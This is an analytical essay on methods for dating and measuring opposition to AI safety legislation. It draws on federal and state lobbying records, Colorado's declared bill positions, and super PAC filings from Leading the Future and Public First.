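$$Y_{gt} = \alpha_g + \gamma_t + \beta\,(\text{Exposed}_g \times \text{After}_t) + \varepsilon_{gt}$$

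The subscript *g* stands for the group, and each group has its own starting level, *α*. *Exposed* is 1 for the group that the safety rule affects and 0 for the other. The new term, *γ*, captures whatever affected both groups in a given quarter, such as the release of GPT-4. The coefficient *β* is the extra change in the exposed group after the event. With only one group, *γ* and *After* both vary only with time and their effects can't be separated, so the national total can't be used to estimate *β*.

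The method still assumes that the boom affected both groups about equally, whether the groups are states with and without a safety bill or topics within the federal reports. It also misses reactions that came before the rule unless the analyst moves the event date back to the rule's first public sign.

### Comparing safety bills with other AI topics

To test by topic, an analyst would divide the AI lobbying reported by companies and trade associations into work on bills about testing, catastrophic risk or preemption, and work on everything else, such as deepfakes, research funding and chip exports. The analyst would have to exclude safety groups, because they name safety bills more than anyone and their growth would look like a reaction against safety advocacy.

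If opponents were reacting to gains for AI safety, lobbying on the safety bills should grow by a larger percentage after each gain than the industry's other lobbying. If the industry was simply growing, both should grow at about the same rate.

Lobbyists can't name a bill in their filings before it has a name, so lobbying on a safety bill will always seem to start with the bill. It should therefore be compared with lobbying on new AI bills on other subjects. If a testing bill attracts forty corporate clients in its first two quarters and a deepfake bill of similar prominence attracts ten, the gap is evidence of a special effort against safety rules. If both attract forty, companies are just responding to new AI bills, whatever the subject.

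The number of AI bills a company names in its lobbying reports depends partly on how carefully it fills in the forms. Members of Congress introduced at least 48 bills to regulate AI in 2023. Microsoft reported lobbying on at least 12 AI bills, Google on four, and Meta and Amazon on three each, while Apple reported AI lobbying without naming a single AI bill, according to an article republished by Raw Story. Microsoft may have lobbied on four times as many AI bills as Meta, or it may just write fuller reports. Comparing each company with its own earlier reports would remove most of this problem.

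Many lobbying reports also mix topics. One from 2024 in the U.S. Senate database lists bills on sexual deepfakes, export controls, research funding and AI testing. It would count as a safety report if one mention were enough, though testing was a small part of the list. Counting individual bills would be more accurate than classifying whole reports.

Lobbying reports can also mislead by repeating old text. A report signed in January 2026 still listed the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, which had expired a year earlier when the Congress considering it ended. The lobbyist had probably copied the list from an older filing. The rise-and-fall test depends on whether lobbying on safety bills fell after the threat had gone, and reports like this would make it appear to continue.

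Most filings would still lack a position, though filers occasionally volunteer one. According to ProPublica, the Center for AI Policy, a safety group, registered to "Support legislation that mitigates catastrophic risks" from advanced AI. Another registration, apparently for the same group, lists only "Issues related to artificial intelligence and technology". An analyst who saw only the second description might mistake the group for a software company.

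### Who registered first

Registration dates are another test, because groups on both sides can be looked up by name in the federal lobbying database. For example, U.S. Senate records give March 11, 2024, as the effective registration date for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants safeguards on AI. The table lists that date with those of other safety groups, two AI developers and two opponents of AI regulation. Three policy events are included in italics.

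| Effective date | Organization | Lobbyists | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz | Its own | Opponent |
| January 23, 2023 | Anthropic | Outside firm | Developer |
| July 14, 2023 | Center for AI Policy | Outside firm | Safety |
| September 11, 2023 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Its own | Safety |
| October 3, 2023 | OpenAI | Its own | Developer |
| *October 30, 2023* | *Biden signs his order* | | |
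| November 20, 2023 | Center for AI Policy | Its own | Safety |
| February 5, 2024 | Control AI, a British group | Outside lobbyist | Safety |
| *February 7, 2024* | *SB 1047 introduced* | | |
| March 11, 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Its own | Safety |
| March 19, 2024 | Anthropic | Its own | Developer |
| *January 20, 2025* | *Trump revokes Biden's order* | | |
| February 17, 2025 | Alliance for the Future | Outside firm | Opponent |
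| March 1, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | BGR, an outside firm | Opponent |
| March 1, 2025 | Encode AI | Its own | Safety |
| April 15, 2025 | AI Policy Network | Its own | Safety |
| July 1, 2025 | Control AI's US arm | Its own | Safety |
| October 27, 2025 | Alliance for Secure AI Action | Its own | Safety |

Andreessen Horowitz is the most important case because its co-founder Marc Andreessen was an early and loud critic of AI regulation. The database dates the start of the firm's lobbying to more than six months before the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023. Axios reported in October 2023 that the firm had registered to lobby for the first time and had spent $120,000 in the third quarter, which could be misread to mean that it started lobbying after the commitments.

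Andreessen Horowitz originally set up its lobbying operation for cryptocurrency, however, and later added AI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)* shows two registrations. The earlier one covers securities law and digital assets such as cryptocurrency, with no mention of AI. The later one adds health law and "Artificial Intelligence legislation", and it comes before the firm's first quarterly report, which would have been due in April 2023. If the filings are in chronological order, the firm registered to lobby on AI before the Senate hearing in May and before any policy gain.

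OpenAI's lobbying registration took effect 27 days before Biden signed his executive order on AI. By then, work on the order was well advanced and Senator Wiener had published the outline that became SB 1047. The timing is therefore consistent with OpenAI registering because it expected regulation, but a company growing that fast would have needed lobbyists soon anyway.

One rough test of the reaction theory is to check who registered to lobby within 90 days after major policy events. No opponent in the table did so after Biden's order or the introduction of SB 1047. Two opponents and two safety groups did so after Trump revoked the order, but a new president and Congress explain that cluster better than any safety gain does. The safety side also kept adding lobbyists through 2025, when it made few policy gains in Washington. This is consistent with the idea that safety groups were organizing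 against an industry lobby that already existed.

This list is weak evidence because it is hand-picked and includes only two opponents. A proper test would look up everyone who publicly opposed a given safety bill. It would also have to account for the database's separate entries for each pairing of a client and a lobbying firm. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a safety group founded in 2014, has an entry dated February 18, 2026, but that records the hiring of one firm, not when the group first took an interest in AI. Several dates in the table fall on the first of a month, and Andreessen Horowitz's falls on New Year's Day. Some filers evidently chose a convenient date, so differences of a few days are not meaningful.

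For an organization that registered to lobby long before ChatGPT, such as the Chamber of Commerce, a historian would have to search its quarterly reports for the first one that lists an AI safety bill.

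## State lobbying records on individual AI bills

State records often make it easier than federal ones to find when an organization first lobbied on a safety bill. California, New York and Colorado require lobbyists to identify the bills they work on, and Colorado also requires them to declare each client's position. State records also provide a comparison group, which national totals lack, because many companies lobby in several states and only some of those states have had a safety bill.

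### What three states make lobbyists report

| | California | New York | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| When lobbyists report | Every three months | Every two months | Within 72 hours of starting work on a bill, during the session |
| Bill identified | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Client's position | No | No | Supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring |

The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) explains California's rules with a sample form from an invented lobbying firm. The firm earned $9,000 from an association of care providers for work on three bills, and $10,000 from another client for work on two. AB 268 appears under both clients, but the form doesn't show whether they were on the same side or how much of the $19,000 was for that bill.

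California lobbyists list only bills they have "actively lobbied", which means that someone spoke to an official about the bill or had instructions to do so. They must leave out bills they are only monitoring. A company therefore first lists SB 1047 in the quarter when it began trying to influence the bill, and it may have been worried for months by then. The reports do cover some of that earlier period, because if a client pays a firm to monitor a bill and then, within a year, authorizes it to lobby on the same matter, the firm must report the earlier payments and the date of the authorization.

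California's spending totals also cover different things from the federal ones. If a client pays a firm $15,000 for state lobbying, $10,000 for lobbying Congress and $25,000 for court work, the firm reports only the $15,000 in California. Federal reports can include state work, but California's totals can include large sums for advertising campaigns, which federal reports mostly omit.

New York's lobbying reports each cover two months, compared with three in California, and the state has published them as a dataset going back to 2019. Anyone can search for the bills a lobbyist worked on, but not for whether the client supported or opposed them. *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026), by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, supports a bill that would make lobbyists disclose the client's position. It lists Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and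 Idaho as states that already require this.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbyist FAQs* explains that the state's 72-hour rule also applies when a client changes its position. The records can therefore show, to within a few days, when a company moved from monitoring a bill to opposing it. The category "amending" is harder to interpret, because a client may want to amend a bill to strengthen it or to weaken it.

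### Declared-position data end before the AI bills

*CHORUS* (2024) introduces a dataset of positions that organizations took on bills in 17 states, drawn from lobbying and testimony records. The Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2024) reports that the dataset holds about 13 million positions, the earliest from 1997. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) describes some 130,000 positions on bills in Congress that the transparency group MapLight recorded between 2005 and 2018.

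CHORUS stops in 2022, so neither dataset covers SB 1047 or any later AI safety bill. CHORUS could still supply a baseline for judging later opposition. If a chamber of commerce opposed most bills that put new duties on business between 2010 and 2022, its opposition to an AI safety bill in 2025 is ordinary behavior rather than a reaction to the safety movement in particular. The same opposition would be stronger evidence of such a reaction if the chamber had usually stayed neutral on technology bills.

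### SB 1047: known sides, uncertain starting dates

Most of the AI companies that SB 1047 would have covered had major reservations about it, according to *California's Approach to AI Governance* from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. Pluribus News reported that Google, OpenAI and Meta spoke out against the bill while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation. The Signal (2024) lists Anthropic and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, among the bill's supporters.

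Anthropic's support came late and was qualified. In a July 2024 letter, the company asked for substantial changes to the bill. On August 21, after legislators had made many of them, its chief executive wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the new version probably outweighed the costs. A record with one position per company would not show this change. Neither would California's quarterly form, which has no place for a position and would cover both letters in the same quarter.

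The dates of public statements suggest that opposition to the bill arose between the California Senate's vote in May and the final votes in late August. Senator Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz on July 1 about its public comments on the bill, so the firm's criticism began before then. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2, arguing that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's position in AI. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter on August 21, a week before the Assembly voted.

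But a public letter is a poor guide to when lobbying began. Companies usually start with private meetings and go public when those haven't worked or when a vote is near. The letters confirm that opponents had organized before the final votes, as the concessions of August 15 already implied, but they don't show whether that happened when Wiener introduced the bill, when the Senate passed it, or earlier.

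Two California records, used together, could settle much of the question of when opposition to SB 1047 arose. Lobbying reports would show the quarter in which each organization first named the bill. The analyses that legislative committees publish before hearings usually list the organizations that have registered support or opposition. Reading these in order would show which organizations were listed in the spring and which appeared only in the summer.

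Press reports can partly separate newcomers from companies that already lobbied in Sacramento. LAist reported that Amazon spent more than $918,000 on California lobbying in the third quarter of 2024, triple what it had spent in the same quarter of 2023. Amazon therefore spent about $300,000 in that earlier quarter, and Wiener didn't publish his outline of a safety law until its last month, September. Google had also been lobbying the state for years. The likelier newcomers are AI startups. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, told Pluribus News that the industry had activated a network of AI companies. Klein wasn't neutral, since his group backed the bill, but venture capital firms have a ready-made network in the companies they invest in. A startup that signed a letter at its investor's request, without hiring a lobbyist, wouldn't appear in the lobbying reports.

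OpenAI was also new to lobbying. Its international lobbying team grew from three people in early 2023 to 35 by the summer of 2024, according to Financial Times figures cited by The Signal. But the company was expanding its lobbying in many countries at once, so a California bill can explain only a small part of that growth.

### Google's record quarter was about journalism

Spending totals, taken alone, seem to be strong evidence of a reaction to SB 1047. Google reported spending more than $10.7 million on California lobbying from July to September 2024, the quarter in which the bill passed and Newsom vetoed it. CalMatters (2024) called it the largest quarterly total by any organization in a decade.

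Nearly all of Google's record lobbying spending in California that quarter concerned issues other than SB 1047. Google gave $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. The two groups spent almost all of that money on media consulting and advertisements against bills that would have made technology companies pay for news. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) also links the record spending to AB 886, one of the news bills. The two payments left about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on in the state that quarter, including SB 1047.

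Lobbying in Sacramento was also growing overall. Organizations spent nearly $420 million in the first nine months of 2024, or about $140 million a quarter, compared with an average of $121 million a quarter in 2023. A company whose spending rose by 15 percent in 2024 was roughly matching the overall increase.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When Wiener introduced SB 53, the companies that had fought SB 1047 already had lobbyists who knew the subject, so opposition to the new bill is weak evidence about how opposition first arose. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, this time without first demanding a rewrite. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom to propose that California treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements. OpenAI's letter does not fit neatly as support or opposition, because it accepted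 the idea of safety rules but tried to shift control of them away from the state.

NetChoice, a long-established trade association for internet companies, and the American Innovators Network, an industry group, lobbied against New York's RAISE Act before the legislature approved it in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). On June 13, the day after the vote, the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, complained that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling legislators to rally opposition, the National Law Review reported.

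The same groups then appealed to Governor Kathy Hochul. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged her to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year, according to state disclosure records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract covered recruiting local people to speak up and organizing online petitions. The network had also spent more than $100,000 since the beginning of June on digital advertising about the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

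This second round of lobbying is the best evidence from New York that opponents were reacting to a gain by safety advocates. The legislature's vote was a gain with a known date, it could still be reversed, and opponents kept spending after it. They had an unusually good reason to, because a New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and bargain over changes in the meantime. San Francisco Public Press describes how technology lobbyists used that time. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended law cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. But groups that were already lobbying against the bill in the spring would presumably have gone on to lobby the governor, so the vote prolonged their campaign rather than starting it.

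Large technology companies had been increasing their state lobbying since 2023, with Alphabet and Meta concentrating on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The bill's sponsors say opponents spent "millions" against it. The two amounts above total about $350,000, so the rest would have to come from other companies and groups.

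Searching lobbying records for technology companies could miss some of the opposition to New York's RAISE Act. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include universities as well as companies, paid for advertisements against the bill. A university in the alliance could count as an opponent even if its own lobbyists never named the bill.

### Colorado's dated positions

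Colorado's records come closest to showing who began lobbying on a bill and when. The lobbying list for the state's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination contains about 90 clients, counting different spellings of the same name as one. Roughly four in five had a start date within two weeks of the bill's introduction on April 10.

Fourteen clients opposed the bill at some point. Ten were companies or business groups, and eight of those ten declared their opposition before the Senate passed the bill on May 3. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce followed on May 7, a day before final passage. The records date the Computer & Communications Industry Association's opposition from May 24, a week after the governor signed the bill.

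The other four opponents were unions, which probably had different objections from a chamber of commerce. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed the bill from April 12, switched to "amending" on May 4 and was only monitoring it two days later. More than half of the clients chose "amending" at some point, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado. Only Consumer Reports declared support. The list includes no AI safety groups, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz are also absent, as one would expect for a law that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

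A few start dates come before the bill's introduction. Amazon's earliest is March 1, and three trade associations list April 1. They may have anticipated the bill, but these dates all fall on the first of a month, so lobbyists may have entered the start of a reporting period rather than the day they began work on the bill.

HB 25-1212, a bill on AI and public safety from early 2025, is a much better example of opposition to AI safety. Two safety groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, lobbied for it, as did the ACLU of Colorado and four unions. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* lists ten opponents. The table shows when each first declared opposition and its position on the 2024 act.

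| Opponent of the 2025 bill | Opposed from | Position on the 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | February 1 | Amending |
| United Airlines | February 1 | Amending |
| Colorado Competitive Council | February 18 | Amending |
| Colorado Chamber of Commerce | February 20 | Monitoring, then amending |
| Colorado Bankers Association | February 24 | Amending |
| Colorado Technology Association | February 24 | Amending |
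| Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce | February 25 | Opposing |
| Comcast | February 27 | Monitoring, then amending |
| Douglas County Business Alliance | March 2 | Not on the list |
| Colorado's cable television association | March 6 | Amending |

Nine of the ten had already lobbied on the 2024 act, but the Secure AI Project and Encode AI had not. The new organizations on this bill were therefore on the safety side, and the opponents were an existing business lobby that had taken up a new subject.

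They turned to it quickly. Comcast and the bankers' association began monitoring the bill on February 14, the same day the Secure AI Project declared its support. The bankers opposed it ten days later, and Comcast did so after thirteen days. Eight of the nine returning opponents had only sought amendments in 2024, so they also took a harder position this time. That shift may reflect differences between the two bills more than any change in attitude toward AI regulation. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if a safety bill redirects lobbyists who were already working in Denver, and that redirection would barely show up in a count of AI lobbyists there.

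Among the AI developers, Google, Amazon and Apple only monitored the 2025 bill, and Microsoft and Meta don't appear on its list, though both had lobbied on the 2024 act. Google would count as neutral if classified by its own filings, but TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google, opposed the bill.

### When a declared position misleads

The later fights over Colorado's 2024 act show that a recorded position can be hard to interpret without knowing what the bill would do. SB 25-318, which would have narrowed the act, lasted only a week in spring 2025. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* lists the Colorado Technology Association and an association of lawyers who represent employees as opponents. The technology companies probably opposed the bill because it changed the act too little, and the lawyers probably because it changed the act too much. The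 health insurer Cigna was the only client to declare support.

Counting the entries on that list would be even more misleading. Bent County, a rural county in the southeast of the state, has eight entries because two lobbying firms and six people recorded themselves as monitoring the bill on its behalf. They did the same for a cinema owners' association and several other clients, all on May 2, which suggests that a team entered a prominent bill for everyone it represents.

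More than 150 lobbyists took part in the special session of August 2025, when legislators considered four bills on the act, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The final replacement went from introduction to signature in 13 days in May 2026. The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross Disability Coalition testified for it (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), even though it removed the duty to prevent discrimination. After two years of delays, they may have preferred a weaker law that would take effect. Coding every supporter of the 2026 bill as an opponent of regulation would misclassify these two groups.

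### Comparing the same companies across states

Researchers can use state lobbying records to compare one company's lobbying in two states over the same period. Suppose a company has six lobbyists in California and four in a state without a safety bill. A year later, after California legislators have introduced a safety bill, the company has nine in California and five in the other state. The AI boom, the company's growth and the release of a new model affected both offices, so the one lobbyist added in the other state is an estimate of their combined effect. California gained three, so the extra two are an estimate of the bill's effect.

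With many companies, states and quarters, the calculation becomes

$$L_{cst} = \alpha_{cs} + \gamma_{ct} + \beta\,\text{Bill}_{st} + \varepsilon_{cst}$$

*L* is the number of lobbyists that company *c* has in state *s* in quarter *t*, and *Bill* is 1 once the state has a safety bill and 0 otherwise. The other terms mean the same as in the event study with a comparison group, except that *α* is the company's usual number of lobbyists in that state and *γ* is the effect of anything that changes its lobbying in every state that quarter.

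The measure has to apply to a company in both states, which rules out counting mentions of the safety bill. An analyst could use the number of registered lobbyists, or total spending after removing advertising campaigns like Google's.

This design would deal with the boom, the largest problem in the federal data. Because it compares each state with its own past, it would also handle most differences in disclosure rules, as long as each state's rules stayed the same. Legislative calendars also differ. Colorado's regular session ends in May and California's runs through August, so the analyst should compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

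Several biases would remain, and they would affect the estimate in different directions. Legislators introduce safety bills where the industry is based. Wiener represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and a growing company might add lobbyists faster in its home state than elsewhere even without a safety bill. That would make *β* too large. One could check whether lobbying in California was already growing faster than in other states before September 2023.

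Anticipation would make *β* too small, as it does in the federal data. BSA, a software trade association, produced a line-by-line rewrite of Colorado's act in December 2024, but the bill to narrow the act didn't appear until the end of April. BSA's recorded lobbying on that bill starts on May 1, when it was listed only as monitoring.

Companies' lobbying decisions in different states are also connected. If companies expect other legislatures to copy California, they will hire lobbyists in those states too, and the comparison will understate the effect. That expectation would have been reasonable, since New York later moved its law closer to California's. A company with a fixed budget might instead move lobbyists from less active states to Sacramento, which would overstate the effect.

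Only a handful of states have had a safety bill that looked likely to pass, so one unrelated lobbying fight in one of them, such as California's over payments for news, could change the result. Comparing AI developers' lobbying with that of hospitals or insurers in the same state would help account for an unrelated rise in all lobbying there, which would affect both groups.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison for AI safety bills. It would require matching New York's and California's filings, company by company, with those from states without a bill. Researchers would first have to standardize the company names, since Colorado's lists alone contain three spellings of Amazon.

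## What super PAC filings show about when opponents organized

Super PACs have to report the date of each large donation and whether an election ad supports or opposes a candidate. Federal lobbying reports contain neither. But the first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, formed only in August 2025, almost two years after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its filings can show when people who already opposed AI regulation escalated their efforts, but not when they began to oppose it.

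### What a super PAC has to disclose

A super PAC must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. The registration form lists the date the committee passed that amount, its treasurer and banks, and any affiliated committees. Founders may have planned for months before registering, so the registration date is the latest they could have started organizing.

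After registering, the committee files regular reports that list each large donation with its date and the donor's name and employer. The reports also list the committee's payments, with the recipient and purpose of each.

Independent expenditures have much shorter deadlines. These are payments for messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, planned without any campaign's involvement. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000, or within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last weeks before an election. A historian can therefore date most attacks on a candidate to within a couple of days.

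Donors' names can take much longer to appear. The first financial report from Leading the Future (2026) covers August 15 to December 31, 2025. The committee filed it on January 30, 2026, 161 days after its first large gifts arrived.

The filings also show only which candidate the money supported or opposed, not which of the candidate's many positions motivated the spending. The ads don't help much. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both, and neither mentioned AI. Researchers have to infer the purpose of the spending from what a committee says about itself and which candidates it chooses.

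### The dates of Leading the Future's money

Leading the Future raises the money and passes most of it to two affiliated super PACs, which buy the ads. Think Big backs Democrats, while American Mission backs Republicans. The registration dates in the table come from an FEC complaint by the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that wants tighter rules on money in elections. The gift dates come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of an online tracker run by the writer Molly White. Policy events are in italics.

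| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| *June 12, 2025* | *New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act* |
| *July 1, 2025* | *The Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws* |
| August 15, 2025 | Leading the Future registers |
| August 20, 2025 | American Mission registers |
| August 22, 2025 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz give $12.5 million each |
| September 12, 2025 | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, give $12.5 million each |
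| *September 29, 2025* | *California's governor signs SB 53* |
| October 21, 2025 | The investor Ron Conway gives $500,000 to Think Big |
| *December 19, 2025* | *New York's governor signs the RAISE Act* |
| February 11, 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz's firm gives $25 million |

Leading the Future registered 64 days after the RAISE Act passed and 45 days after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Both gaps fall within the 90-day window used earlier for lobbying registrations.

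The 90-day window proves little because safety advocates were winning so often. Every day from June 12, 2025 to March 19, 2026 fell within 90 days of the RAISE Act's passage, the moratorium's defeat, or the signing of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Any opposing committee that formed in those nine months would have passed the test.

The founders' goals suggest a link to the moratorium. Leading the Future says it will back candidates who support a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The moratorium would have done the same. After it was defeated 99–1 in the Senate, its supporters needed to replace senators or give them more reason to fear the industry, and a super PAC is a way to do both.

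The network's choice of targets points to the RAISE Act. The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to Particle News. New York and California had the country's two most prominent AI safety bills that summer. According to Citation Needed's data, all of the $8.2 million the network had spent opposing candidates by the end of the 2026 campaign went against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress in New York. That spending is the clearest sign in these filings that someone was spending money against AI safety in particular.

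The dates don't show whether the founders were reacting to the RAISE Act or to the failure of the moratorium, because the two events were only 19 days apart. The difference matters because a super PAC formed in response to the RAISE Act would be a reaction to a policy gain, while one formed because the moratorium failed would be the next stage of the opponents' own campaign. The dates also don't rule out an earlier start. Four people supplied nearly all the money, so the founders could have set up the committee in a few weeks, but they could also have been discussing it since the spring.

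Later gains for AI safety brought in very little new money. After Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the network's reported gifts were Conway's $500,000, a few smaller sums and the $25 million of February 2026. That $25 million was probably the second half of a pledge made the summer before, although Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) links it to the growing patchwork of state rules, and it came 54 days after the RAISE Act became law. The network announced more than $100 million in pledges at its launch, and it would have been well short of that if Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged only $25 million alongside the Brockmans' $50 million.

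The lack of new money isn't strong evidence against a reaction, however, because the network still had money to spend. Leading the Future had $39.3 million left at the end of 2025.

### Why the announced $125 million was about $51 million in the filings

Leading the Future said it and its affiliated groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Their FEC filings for the same period show $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The four large donors gave $50 million of that. The rest came from Conway, the AI company Perplexity and a company apparently controlled by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

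Pledges probably explain most of the $74 million difference. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Brockmans were to give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. If Andreessen and Horowitz had made the same promise, the announced total would break down roughly as follows.

| Part of the announced total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gifts in the 2025 filings | $51 million |
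| Second half of the Andreessen and Horowitz pledge | $25 million |
| Second half of the Brockmans' pledge | $25 million |
| Remainder, probably held by groups that don't file with the FEC | $24 million |
| Announced | $125 million |

The network's own cash figures support the last part of this estimate. It said it had $70 million on hand at the end of 2025, while its super PACs reported $49.6 million. Nonprofits such as Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group, presumably held the other $20 million.

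Leading the Future's next announcement supports the idea that the $125 million included pledges. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the announced total had grown to more than $140 million by April 2026. That is about $15 million more than in January, but the super PAC had received $25 million in the meantime. If the $125 million had included only money already received, the new total should have been at least $150 million.

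The Brockmans never paid the second half of their pledge. In June 2026 Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The announced figures therefore seem to have included $25 million that the network never received.

Accounts of what the network had actually received by 2026 also give $125 million, but in those accounts the figure comes from a counting error. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers January to March and lists the February gift on three lines. The first shows $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, the legal name of Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. The other two attribute $12.5 million of the same money to each founder. The three lines add up to $50 million, but the report's total for contributions is $25 million.

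The Campaign Legal Center's complaint counts the same $50 million twice. It lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, for a total of more than $125 million. Koltai gives the same total. The correct figure for Leading the Future is $75.1 million.

Transfers inside the network can also inflate the total. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission, so adding up all three committees' receipts counts that $40 million twice and gives about $116 million. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million leaves out most of the transfers but apparently still includes $5 million that went to Think Big. Excluding that $5 million, the network raised about $75.9 million from outside donors.

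NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI in 2025, but that $15 million total is more than the committee could have spent. It raised $50.3 million that year and had $39.3 million left, so it can't have spent more than about $11 million. Think Big and American Mission, both super PACs, received $10 million of that, which leaves at most about $1 million for Build American AI, a nonprofit. If Build American AI had much more, the money came from donors whose names and donation dates aren't public.

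### Money for state elections

Around the time Leading the Future launched, Meta confirmed that it was setting up a California super PAC called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Particle News reports that Meta planned to put tens of millions of dollars into it to support pro-AI candidates. Meta had pushed for the moratorium, and after the moratorium was defeated, trying to influence who ran the largest state was a natural next step.

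Another, simpler explanation for the timing is that Californians would elect a new governor and most of their legislature in November 2026. SB 53 was also close to its final votes in August 2025, so Meta could have been reacting to that bill, to the moratorium's defeat or to both.

A super PAC for state elections files with the state, so a researcher who uses only FEC data would miss Meta's California spending, even if it exceeded that of some federal committees.

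Leading the Future also has a state arm, American Mission Florida, to which it gave $3 million on March 4, 2026. Leading the Future's federal report lists the payment but not the ads it paid for. According to the Campaign Legal Center, the Florida committee supported Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

### Public First organized second

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public First, a network that wants stronger AI safeguards, launched months after its rival, Leading the Future, to counter it. In election spending, then, the safety side was reacting to its opponents.

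Public First also has separate arms for the two parties. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both. A 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action, provides most of the money.

The AI developer Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. By early November 2026, Public First Action had passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, according to the filings Koltai examined. If Anthropic's condition covers the full $40 million, other donors must have supplied at least $24.3 million, and the public doesn't know who they are. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the group, said in the spring of 2026 that it had more than $50 million on hand. Anthropic had given $20 million by then and was the only donor the group had named.

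Some of Public First's donors are publicly known because they gave directly to a super PAC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Transfers can distort totals here as well, because $4.3 million of the $4.4 million Public First PAC spent went to the network's two party arms.

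The Brockmans' gifts seem to have helped a second super PAC on the safety side attract support. OpenAI staff had criticized Greg Brockman's donation as an effort by the company's leadership to block regulation. In July 2026, Stan reports, some staff pledged a joint gift of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that supports strict AI rules and opposes what it sees as AI billionaires' attempts to buy elections.

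Safety groups had been lobbying Congress since 2023, so this evidence does not show that the safety movement as a whole began as a response to industry money. Leading the Future had a target in New York largely because safety groups had succeeded there. But after the summer of 2025, each side's fundraising gave the other a reason to raise more, as Meyer and Staggenborg describe in their work on opposing movements.

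### What the networks bought in 2026

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Most of that $21.3 million supported Bores. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, which leaves about $13 million that Public First spent in his favor. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher figure for Public First, about $15 million.

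Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack was probably meant in part to frighten legislators elsewhere, and it may have done so, but it didn't give the district a candidate who opposed safety rules.

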